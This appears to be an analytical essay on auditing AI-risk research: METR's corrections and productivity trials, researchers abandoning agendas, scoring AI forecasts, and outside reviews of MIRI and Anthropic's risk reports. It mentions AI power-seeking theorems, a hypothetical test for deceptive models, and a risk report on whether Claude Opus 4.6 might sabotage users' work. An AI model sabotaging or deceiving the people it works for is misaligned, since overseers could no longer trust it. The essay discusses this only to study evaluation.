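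An invented example shows why a flatter curve raises a strong model's 50% horizon. Suppose a model's results establish that it succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks, but METR has few tasks long enough to show where its success rate falls to 50%. The 50% horizon in hours is then h = 3 × 4^(1/β), where β is the slope of the curve. Lowering the slope from 1 to 0.9 raises the horizon from 12 hours to 14. For a weak model, which fails most tasks, a flatter curve lowers the 50% horizon.

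Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that then had the longest horizon, the corrected figure was 11 hours 59 minutes. On the record sheet from the previous section, the case looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | 50% time horizons of recent AI models |
| Error and type | An unjustified penalty in the curve fit; analysis error |
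| Severity | Substantive |
| Who found it | Not named on METR's results page or in Barry's note |
| Latency | 11 days for Claude Opus 4.6; 74 days for Claude Opus 4.5; longer for older models |
| Visibility | One dated line on the results page, a post on X, and Barry's full explanation 17 days later |
| Dependent claims | METR recalculated the horizons of all its models; outsiders' forecasts need separate checks |

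The latency depends on which claim the auditor sampled. METR published its figure for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, shortly before the correction. But Barry calls the penalty the original regularisation, which suggests it goes back to METR's first time horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), published almost a year before the correction. METR released the code for the paper's figures at the time, so anyone could have found the penalty if it was already there.

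METR announced on the results page that it had corrected a regularisation mistake that affected its measurements, but didn't give the size or direction of the change. A reader who had cited the February figure therefore couldn't tell whether the correction mattered. Barry's note supplied the missing details, including a comparison of old and new figures for every model.

The grade of "substantive" is debatable. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) had already warned that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The confidence intervals often allow for a factor of two in either direction. Unlike random noise, however, the penalty raised the estimates for strong models and lowered those for weak ones, which made progress look faster than it was. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. At the original paper's seven-month doubling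 time, that is a little over two months of progress, which is small but relevant to anyone who uses the trend to predict when future capabilities will arrive.

Barry then looked for other problems, because finding one clear mistake made him suspect more. He tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. In one test, he altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its performance strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, much as the penalty had, and without them the curve dropped more steeply.

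Some of the alternatives changed the result more than the correction did. The method that best predicted results on tasks not used to fit it gave every AI model the same slope, and would have put Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 8 hours 20 minutes. Using only METR's private tasks with the usual method gave 7 hours 11 minutes. Barry presented these as reasonable choices, not corrections, and the results stayed within the published confidence intervals. An auditor who records only the acknowledged mistake would get a poor idea of how uncertain the figure is.

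METR's recalculation doesn't update forecasts that other people had already built on the old figures. An auditor has to check which version of the data each forecast uses and whether its author has rerun it. Forecasters who relied on the general trend may have little to change, but those who used the latest model as a starting point without allowing for uncertainty have more to revise.

### Planned revisions

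On 29 January 2026, five weeks before the correction, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a planned revision that is easy to confuse with the correction. METR kept its method but enlarged the set of tasks, because most of the original ones took human contractors eight hours or less and AI models were improving so quickly that it needed longer ones. The results page still shows the 1.0 and 1.1 figures as separate series, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the new version and the modelling correction separately.

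An auditor can tell a correction from a revision by asking whether the old figure was wrong by the standard its authors had set. The penalty made the old figure wrong by that standard, because METR meant to report the best-fitting curve and did not, so fixing it was a correction. Changing the task set was a revision, because METR had described the older set openly and the old scores are still valid for those tasks. As part of the revision, METR also removed some tasks it had found to be flawed, and those removals were corrections. An auditor should enter them separately if one of them affected a sampled claim.

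Treating the whole revision as an admission of error would make METR look careless, but the March correction did fix an error and shouldn't be graded as routine maintenance. Warnings about a method's limits also need a separate column. For example, in May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This didn't correct any earlier figures, but it means readers shouldn't put much weight on some of them. Outsiders have criticised the time horizon graph on other grounds.

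### The developer productivity trial

METR's best-known finding on programmers' productivity probably went out of date without having been wrong. In July 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR reported on a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks. According to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task, and the developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them faster.

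METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. It estimated a 4% cut for the new developers, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

METR warned that even these estimates were unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

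This bias probably makes the measured speedup too low. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI, and AI would save 10% of the time on six and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%, but if the developer withholds two of the four tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will measure 22.5%. METR therefore thought its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speedup. It described its data as only very weak evidence of the size of the improvement and began redesigning the study.

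None of this corrects the 2025 result, which still stands for those developers and the tools of early 2025. Anyone who cites the slowdown as a fact about current AI is making an outdated claim. METR has in effect stopped trusting the trial method to measure current tools, and it said so prominently, in the same article as the new numbers. Its progress report makes a somewhat stronger claim, that the new data suggest recent AI models cause a material speedup, though it then calls the method unreliable. A reader who stopped before that caveat would be more confident than the original update justifies.

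That happened outside METR too. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) objected to posts that presented the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Those posts had picked the larger of two estimates and left out the interval and the warning. METR can't correct other people's posts, but an auditor tracing a claim's consequences should expect to find such errors and attribute them to whoever made them.

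METR also published the trial data, and outsiders used it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found an average speedup of 6% across the sample, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The post opens with a notice that its author fixed a mistake in converting the estimates. The correction is visible but, like METR's one-line entry, omits how much the numbers changed.

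The first trial's most lasting lesson was that people misjudge how much AI helps them, in that case by an average of 40 percentage points. METR applied this lesson to its own later work. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR warned that such answers may be too high. It also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

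METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leaned towards the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier finding and had adjusted their estimates closer to the truth, but it also said they might be overreacting to that finding. METR deserves credit for including the second explanation, because an organisation can take a past error so seriously that it makes the opposite one.

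### When researchers reverse an agenda

Researchers who abandon an agenda seldom publish a correction notice, but Turner describes two such reversals in his log. The first concerns theorems he had spent thousands of hours on. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores an AI system's behaviour with a number called reward. The theorems cover systems that are optimal at obtaining reward or that come from a good enough learning algorithm. The best known show that, in many environments and for most reward functions, an optimal system tends to keep its options open, which he described as seeking power. People worried about AI risk cited this as a reason to expect advanced AI to do the same.

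Turner dates his change of mind to July 2022. He now thinks reward often just determines how strongly each piece of experience changes the system during training. A system trained with reward need not be trying to obtain it, just as a dog that learned a trick for biscuits may perform it without thinking of biscuits. The proofs remain valid, but they describe optimal systems, and the inference from those to trained systems is much weaker than he had assumed.

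Because of this distinction, later papers that use the theorems to predict how a trained AI will behave need a new argument for that step, or at least a caveat, while papers that extend the theorems as mathematics need no revision. In his log entry, Turner frankly admits a central error, but he names no papers, his own or others', that need changing. A reader who comes to the theorems through a citation will not learn of the admission that way.

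Turner's January 2025 entry on steering vectors gives more of the evidence. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour, for example to make it friendlier. Turner had expected that a steering vector could make models more truthful in general. His team's vectors raised the scores of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 by more than 10% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The team then switched to an updated Gemini 1.5, which ordinary written prompts steered much better than before. The vectors couldn't outperform the prompts, and the team ended the project.

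Turner admitted that he had lost a bet and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had been more right than he was. He also asked what the failure implied for the ideas behind the project, which many people who abandon a project never do. He thought it counted slightly against shard theory, his account of AI behaviour as the product of learned modes that different situations activate. The entry doesn't discuss other work that had relied on the same hope, though Turner limits his conclusion to improving benchmark scores and still thinks that steering vectors have uses.

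Google DeepMind's retreat from some of its interpretability work, which Transformer reported, also has a public explanation. In March 2025, the company's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders, which are additional neural networks that split a model's internal activity into many separate features, in the hope that people can understand each one. The team tested whether these features helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. A linear probe, a much simpler detector trained directly on the model's internal activity, did better. The team said it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but did not call them useless.

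Outsiders can judge this reversal more easily than most others because the team published a repeatable test and the decision it led to. As with Turner's steering vectors, a simple method outperformed an elaborate one. Such comparisons are worth looking for early in any agenda, since a promising result means little until someone has tried a simpler method.

The consequences for other people's work are harder to trace. In 2024, the same team released Gemma Scope, a large open collection of sparse autoencoders that outside researchers later used. A paper that used these tools to describe a model's features may be as accurate as before, because the negative results don't make the tools faulty. Papers whose stated purpose was to help detect harmful behaviour now have a weaker justification, though failure on one kind of task doesn't rule out success on others. An auditor could draw 20 such papers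 from before March 2025 and check whether their authors mention the negative results in later versions or in their next papers.

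## How to score forecasts and check who did the scoring

To judge a forecaster, an assessor needs a record of every prediction and its probability, not just a log of mistakes. The assessor also needs a rule for scoring those predictions against the outcomes.

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score. The scorer counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts the stated probability, squares the result, and averages over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 on every question by always saying 50%, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses that score as the baseline for an unskilled predictor.

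Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. The expected cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the stated number, and it is zero when p equals q. Exaggerating or hedging therefore makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

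The logarithmic score is also proper. Its cost is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes:

| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports both kinds of score and notes the same difference for very high and very low probabilities. This difference matters for AI risk, where people often argue about whether the chance of a disaster is 1% or 0.1%. Those two forecasts get nearly the same Brier score.

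Calibration is a separate property, which the scorer checks by grouping the forecasts by probability and seeing, for example, whether about 80% of the events given 80% happened. A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gave every event 30% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another gave 90% to 30 events, of which 27 happened, and 4% to the other 70, of which 3 happened. This forecaster is also well calibrated but scores about 0.06. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that judging by calibration can even penalise useful forecasting, so an assessor should look at calibration alongside a proper score.

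### Baselines, sample sizes and hit rates

A score means little until the assessor compares it with what a simple rule would have scored on the same questions. A rule of always saying 50% is usually too easy to beat. Only about 30% of the yes/no questions on Metaculus, a large forecasting site, end in a yes, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). A forecaster who always says 30% will therefore score about 0.21 there without reading the questions.

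*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tested 24 AI models on events in simulated worlds, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. On its mid-range questions, 23 models beat a constant forecast of 50%, but only 17 beat the base rate, the share of such events that normally happen. A baseline can also be unfairly hard to beat. On questions about rare events, no model beat a constant forecast of 5%, but whoever chose that figure already knew that all the events were unlikely.

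Forecasters can also improve their average scores by answering only easy questions. Metaculus's peer score partly corrects for this by comparing each forecast with others' forecasts on the same question.

Bosse and colleagues point out that, even in a fair comparison, it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one, because each event either happens or doesn't. By the usual statistical standard, an assessor needs about 180 independent questions for a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. None of the AI forecasting records below has nearly that many.

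A hit rate can't show calibration unless each forecast came with a probability. The State of AI Report, an annual review written by investors, ends with about ten predictions for the next year and grades the previous year's. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The 48% would show excellent calibration if its authors gave each prediction an even chance, but bad overconfidence, with a Brier score of 0.35, if they were 80% sure of each. They gave no probabilities, so nobody can say which. They argue, reasonably, that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of their predictions concern unlikely events, but a reader can't test this without knowing how unlikely they thought each event was.

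### Checking the scorer

The assessor should start with the earliest copy of the questions and check whether the wording or the rules for deciding the outcome have changed. State of AI Report's authors promise never to edit a prediction after publication. But in 2023 they predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of specialised chips, and a note in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) says the 2024 slides broadened this to "acquires or builds". The authors then graded the prediction a hit, partly because Sam Altman of OpenAI was reportedly raising huge sums.

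The next check is who decided the outcomes and whether they followed the rules. In 2021 the same authors predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best accuracy, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters. They counted this as a hit because a model reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. Regrading that prediction and the one about chips as misses would lower the strict hit rate from 48% to 45%. The authors also gave a partial hit to a prediction about the November 2026 US elections before anyone had voted. To their credit, they print a reason beside every verdict, so readers can find these problems.

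Graders with no stake in the result also make mistakes. When Bosse and colleagues paid an expert forecaster to recheck 100 outcomes that their AI system had decided, the expert found four errors. Careful checking took 13 minutes a question on average, so an assessor could recheck 20 questions in an afternoon.

The assessor should also count the questions at the start and end. Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions, so a few missing ones are normal. But if forecasters did badly on the missing questions, their score will look better than it should. The assessor should therefore calculate the score with and without any question whose removal is debatable.

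Finally, an assessor has to check whether the forecasts are independent. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who thinks the next US presidential election is a toss-up but answers every question about American politics in 2025 as if one candidate were certain to win. Half the time, this forecaster will rank first. A record of n questions whose outcomes have an average correlation of r carries roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions. Ten questions with an average correlation of 0.3 therefore carry less information than three independent ones. Forecasts about AI are often correlated because one surprisingly good model can settle several of them at once.

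### The AI Digest survey

The best-documented record from the AI risk communities is a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran it with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, 421 people answered some or all of eleven questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that helped to analyse the results, describes the respondents as mostly junior. Half of them expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Seven questions asked for a quantity:

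| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
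| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Respondents could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges did, but this is limited evidence of good calibration because the 906 ranges concern just seven outcomes. On revenue, where the outcome surprised almost everybody, only 58% of the ranges contained it.

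The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the best score was about 81%. Epoch AI found the overshoot slightly puzzling, but the survey's rules may explain part of it. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 71.7%, and some respondents reasoned from that figure. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), o3 had made five attempts at each problem, whereas the survey counted only single-attempt scores.

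The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled out. People who answered before the o3 announcement gave forecasts that were far too low, and AI had already passed their median by the end of 2024. Those who answered afterwards gave forecasts that were about ten points too high.

Respondents underestimated revenue by nearly half. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple. Even from the correct figure, that would have produced at most $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

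AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* passes the first check fairly well because it published its questions in advance. Some outcomes still needed judgement. The RE-Bench question specified all seven tasks, but the winning score covered only five. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error.

A question that the organisers nearly dropped had the largest effect on the score. Four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and both ratings rose. The median for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons was 30%. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that they couldn't resolve this question because OpenAI had changed its framework, but it was counted as a yes in the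 final results. The organisers dropped the fourth question, on persuasion. The median forecasts on the first two questions have a Brier score of 0.14. Including the weapons question raises this to 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project judged the outcomes, chose the scoring method, and also made forecasts. He says in the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for this reason. His anonymity doesn't remove the conflict of interest over his colleagues' ranks. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. The project listed only staff who had agreed to share their names, so lower-ranked colleagues may be missing. There is no sign that Lifland favoured anyone, and his disclosure lets readers discount the ranks.

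The survey's forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but this gives little support for their median date of 2030 for human-level AI. In the same post, Lifland suggests that a naive reading would put human-level AI on track for that date. Respondents who expected it after 2030 did just as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it sooner, or slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant, so the one-year forecasts could not be used to distinguish between the two views.

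### Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, came third in that survey. In January 2026 she published new predictions in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, including five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI could do by the end of the year and five at about 20%. She scored them early, on 13 August, in *Hurtling through 2026*:

| Area | Task at 80% | Verdict | Task at 20% | Verdict |
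|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2, at a top player's level | Not yet |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not yet |
| Designing games | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not yet |
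| Mathematics | The hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her stated probabilities can be used to calculate a Brier score, but the result depends heavily on how the scorer judges the party, the four-minute film and the mathematics paper. Suppose the visual novel counts as done and the other four tasks at 20% remain undone. Her score will be 0.04 if the scorer decides all three doubtful cases in her favor, and 0.22 if the scorer decides them all against her.

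The forecaster is also the judge, with help from two AI models that sometimes disagreed, and several tasks depend on her taste. At least one task changed slightly. In January, the AI had to match a top player of Slay the Spire 2. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave the standard as a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is probably easier to reach. The change did not affect the verdict, but the scorer should use the January wording.

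In August, Cotra thought AI had beaten the mathematics prediction "in spirit", though critics doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write the paper. That doubt is harder to maintain now. Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s. Someone still has to decide whether an AI produced a publishable paper from scratch, as Cotra's wording requires.

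Her forecast for METR's time horizon went out of date even sooner. In January her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, Planned Obsolescence had replaced it with a guess of over 100 hours. The January figure is the one to score, and the revision should count as a separate, later forecast. It may be impossible to score either precisely, given METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours.

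### The scorecard for Situational Awareness

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027 and a government project to build it. Two years later, an outside grader assessed eight of its predictions and judged three on track, one wrong, two open, and two too early to grade.

"On track" is a judgement about a trend and can't be entered in a Brier score. Aschenbrenner also called his central prediction "strikingly plausible" without giving a probability, so even when all the deadlines have passed, a scorer will be able to calculate at most his hit rate, not his calibration.

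The prediction graded as wrong was that openly available AI models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead. In mid-2026, open models were about three to six months behind. A commenter objected that investors clearly still believed in the leading companies' advantage. The grader agreed that this was a separate claim from open models fading, but kept the verdict. The grader had already said that a gap of over 18 months for two generations of models would reverse it. Stating in advance what would reverse a verdict is good practice, and State of AI Report could do the same.

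The choice of predictions to grade needs the same scrutiny. Spending on AI infrastructure had grown faster than Aschenbrenner expected, and the grader counted this as on track. Revenue was well behind his sketch of about $100 billion a year; the most generous estimate was about $60 billion in March 2026. The grader discussed revenue but did not grade it, and grading it would probably have added a second miss. The grader disclosed an interest in attracting readers to the scorecard, and had an AI model help with the research and drafting.

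The prediction of general intelligence by 2027 remains open in December 2026. The grader remarked mid-year that AI had not yet shown it could do research from start to finish. That remark needs rechecking after the autumn's mathematical results, though proving theorems is only part of what Aschenbrenner meant by doing an AI researcher's job.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagree about how suddenly AI will become dangerous, looked in late 2021 for a prediction on which their views would differ. They chose whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Both numbers appear in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano posted in February 2022.

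In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Both Yudkowsky and Christiano had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky's forecast was closer. His Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, where lower is better. Their logarithmic scores differ by exactly the logarithm of two because Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability. Christiano had calculated in advance that a gold medal should double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to his own. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's relative credibility would have risen by a factor of only 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1. He later cautioned that neither of them had studied the question very carefully and that readers could reasonably update less.

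The bet's deadline was unclear because Yudkowsky had mentioned the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that July's contest. Before the contest, Christiano posted detailed rules on the prediction market that reproduces the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He ruled out partial credit, limited the AI to 4.5 hours for each day's problems, and barred companies from making a hundred attempts and reporting the best. He was judging his own forecast, but he published his rules before knowing the result and then conceded.

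One contest is weak evidence about two people's judgement, and this one was especially uninformative. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Christiano might have won with a slightly different set of problems. The doubt about AI's ability didn't last long, since several systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad.

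### Which way the errors ran

In these records, people who worry about AI mostly underestimated how fast it was improving, though critics sometimes suspect them of exaggerating. AI Digest's respondents were too low on hacking, computer use, revenue and weapons risks. Christiano and Yudkowsky were both too low on the Olympiad, and Cotra's 2026 predictions were too low on mathematics and probably on software. Generalists did no better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their record of accuracy.

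There are exceptions. AI Digest's respondents overestimated the SWE-bench score and expected more than three times as much public concern as pollsters found. Cotra's own forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on most benchmarks, though she put revenue at $17 billion. Aschenbrenner erred in the opposite direction on revenue. The State of AI Report says its misses were more often about timing than direction, and gives examples of predictions that came true years late. In 2018, for instance, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the US-China trade war within a year, which didn't happen until 2022. Since the report favors dramatic events with a one-year deadline, its predictions would tend to be early even without a general bias about AI.

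Much of the underestimated AI progress also came from the same few years and methods, so the underestimates amount to far fewer independent observations than their number suggests. They are reasonable grounds for doubting that these forecasters habitually exaggerate near-term progress, but they provide little evidence about whether the forecasters' predictions of catastrophe are too high.

More results are due soon. Cotra set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for her predictions, which include $110 billion in combined yearly revenue for the three AI companies and a 10% chance that AI could almost fully automate AI research. AI Digest's second survey, which closed in January, also covers 2026. State of AI Report has nine predictions open for 2027, one of which its predictions page lists only as "AGI 2027". An assessor who saves all three lists now, before anyone grades them, can check later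 whether the wording changed.

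## How to judge outside reviews of a research agenda

Counting corrections and scoring forecasts both assess individual claims, so neither can show that a group has spent ten years on the wrong problem. A few researchers, like Turner, notice this kind of mistake in their own work, but usually an outsider has to review the whole agenda to find it.

A red-team review of an agenda should start with its assumptions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, pursued an agenda called agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning system would behave. It assumed that such a theory would apply to the AI systems people eventually built, which nobody could test by checking the proofs. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisors about this assumption. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely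 to help if AI transformed the world within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's language models.

The reviewer then lists the steps by which the agenda's results would reduce risk. Suppose a group is developing a test that detects deceptive AI models. The test lowers risk only if it still works on more capable models, companies use it, and they act on a bad result. If those steps have chances of 50%, 40% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones succeed, the chance that all three succeed is 10%. Even if the group made the test work on every future model, that chance would rise only to 20%. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be guesses, but writing them down shows where an agenda is weakest.

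A reviewer should also ask what would show that the agenda is failing, and by when. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for MIRI if the case for the research was not stronger in two or three years. A group that sets no such condition can explain away any disappointing result by saying the work is at an early stage.

Five questions help a reader decide how much weight a review deserves:

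- Who chose and paid the reviewers, and who chose the work they read?
- What could they see? Someone who has only the published report can check its reasoning, but not whether it omits inconvenient evidence.
- Did the full text appear? If anyone had the right to cut or block it, did they use that right?
- Did the people under review answer, accepting or disputing each criticism?
- What money, staff or plans changed, compared with what would have happened without the review?

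### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was considering granting MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI chose five recent results for review. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, partly to see what an extra researcher might contribute, and partly because older work might have involved Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers. Four of the results were about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to settle. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about programs like itself.

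Four advisors reviewed four of the results, with two advisors reading each paper. They were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as reviewers. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety, and the advisors and decision-makers then met for a day. The fifth result, logical induction, got less scrutiny. MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so no outside academic saw it. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, based on a presentation.

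The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one paper was a clear exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Readers could check only part of this judgement. Open Philanthropy published anonymous outside reviews of three papers, along with reviews by the three advisors who agreed to publication. It put off publishing its detailed reasoning about whether the agenda was relevant to AI risk, a question at least as important to the grant, but promised to do so later. Dewey set out his own view in a 2017 forum post.

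Before the criticism arrived, MIRI predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is right, the bad reviews are weak evidence that it had made little. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed by 90% of agendas that had made little progress and by 70% of those that had made a lot. A reader who thought the two equally likely before seeing the reviews should then be only 56% confident that MIRI had made little progress. Open Philanthropy accepted that its assessment was uncertain but saw no better way to make one. MIRI's argument has some force, but it gives a funder little reason to pay, because it implies that outside experts can't readily tell success from failure.

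Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. The larger grant would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, so the decision limited its hiring. But MIRI (2016) announced the money as its largest grant to date and expected it to help double the research team. The review's effect therefore has to be judged against the grant MIRI didn't get, because comparing its income before and after the review would suggest that harsh criticism had increased its funding.

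A year later, Open Philanthropy renewed its support at $3.75 million over three years. That is $1.25 million a year, more than four-fifths of the sum it had decided against in 2016. One reason was a machine-learning researcher's very favourable review of logical induction, the result that the 2016 reviewers had examined least. This new review therefore helped to reverse most of the financial effect of the 2016 review, although Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall.

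### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot version, and METR (2026) reviewed a later report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. Reviewers of a risk report, like reviewers of a research agenda, have to test assumptions and ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR documented its procedure most fully in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

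A small METR team began work on 6 March with a private supplement from Anthropic and could question the company's staff in a shared chat channel. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and the supplement included the survey questions and an internal review of the report. Five of the employees had at first given answers suggesting that the model might be more capable than the report claimed, and Anthropic had asked them to clarify. METR saw only summaries of those exchanges. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April.

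Anthropic could redact or veto METR's review, but did neither. A veto can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. Suppose a reviewer writes ten reviews, four of them damning, and the company blocks three of those four. Readers will see one damning review in seven, or 14%, when the true share is 40%. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was doing the review, which gave some protection against this because readers would have noticed if nothing had appeared.

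METR wrote two versions of its review. METR (2026) recommends the original, which covers the report as METR received it. The updated version drops two criticisms because METR expected Anthropic to fix the passages concerned. Anthropic had written that no survey participant thought the model met the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, although one participant had never directly answered. It had also omitted that the question allowed for only "modest" improvements to the software around the model. Both corrections concerned wording and did not address the survey's main weakness, which was that the lowest answer employees could choose, a chance below 50%, covers both 1% and 49%.

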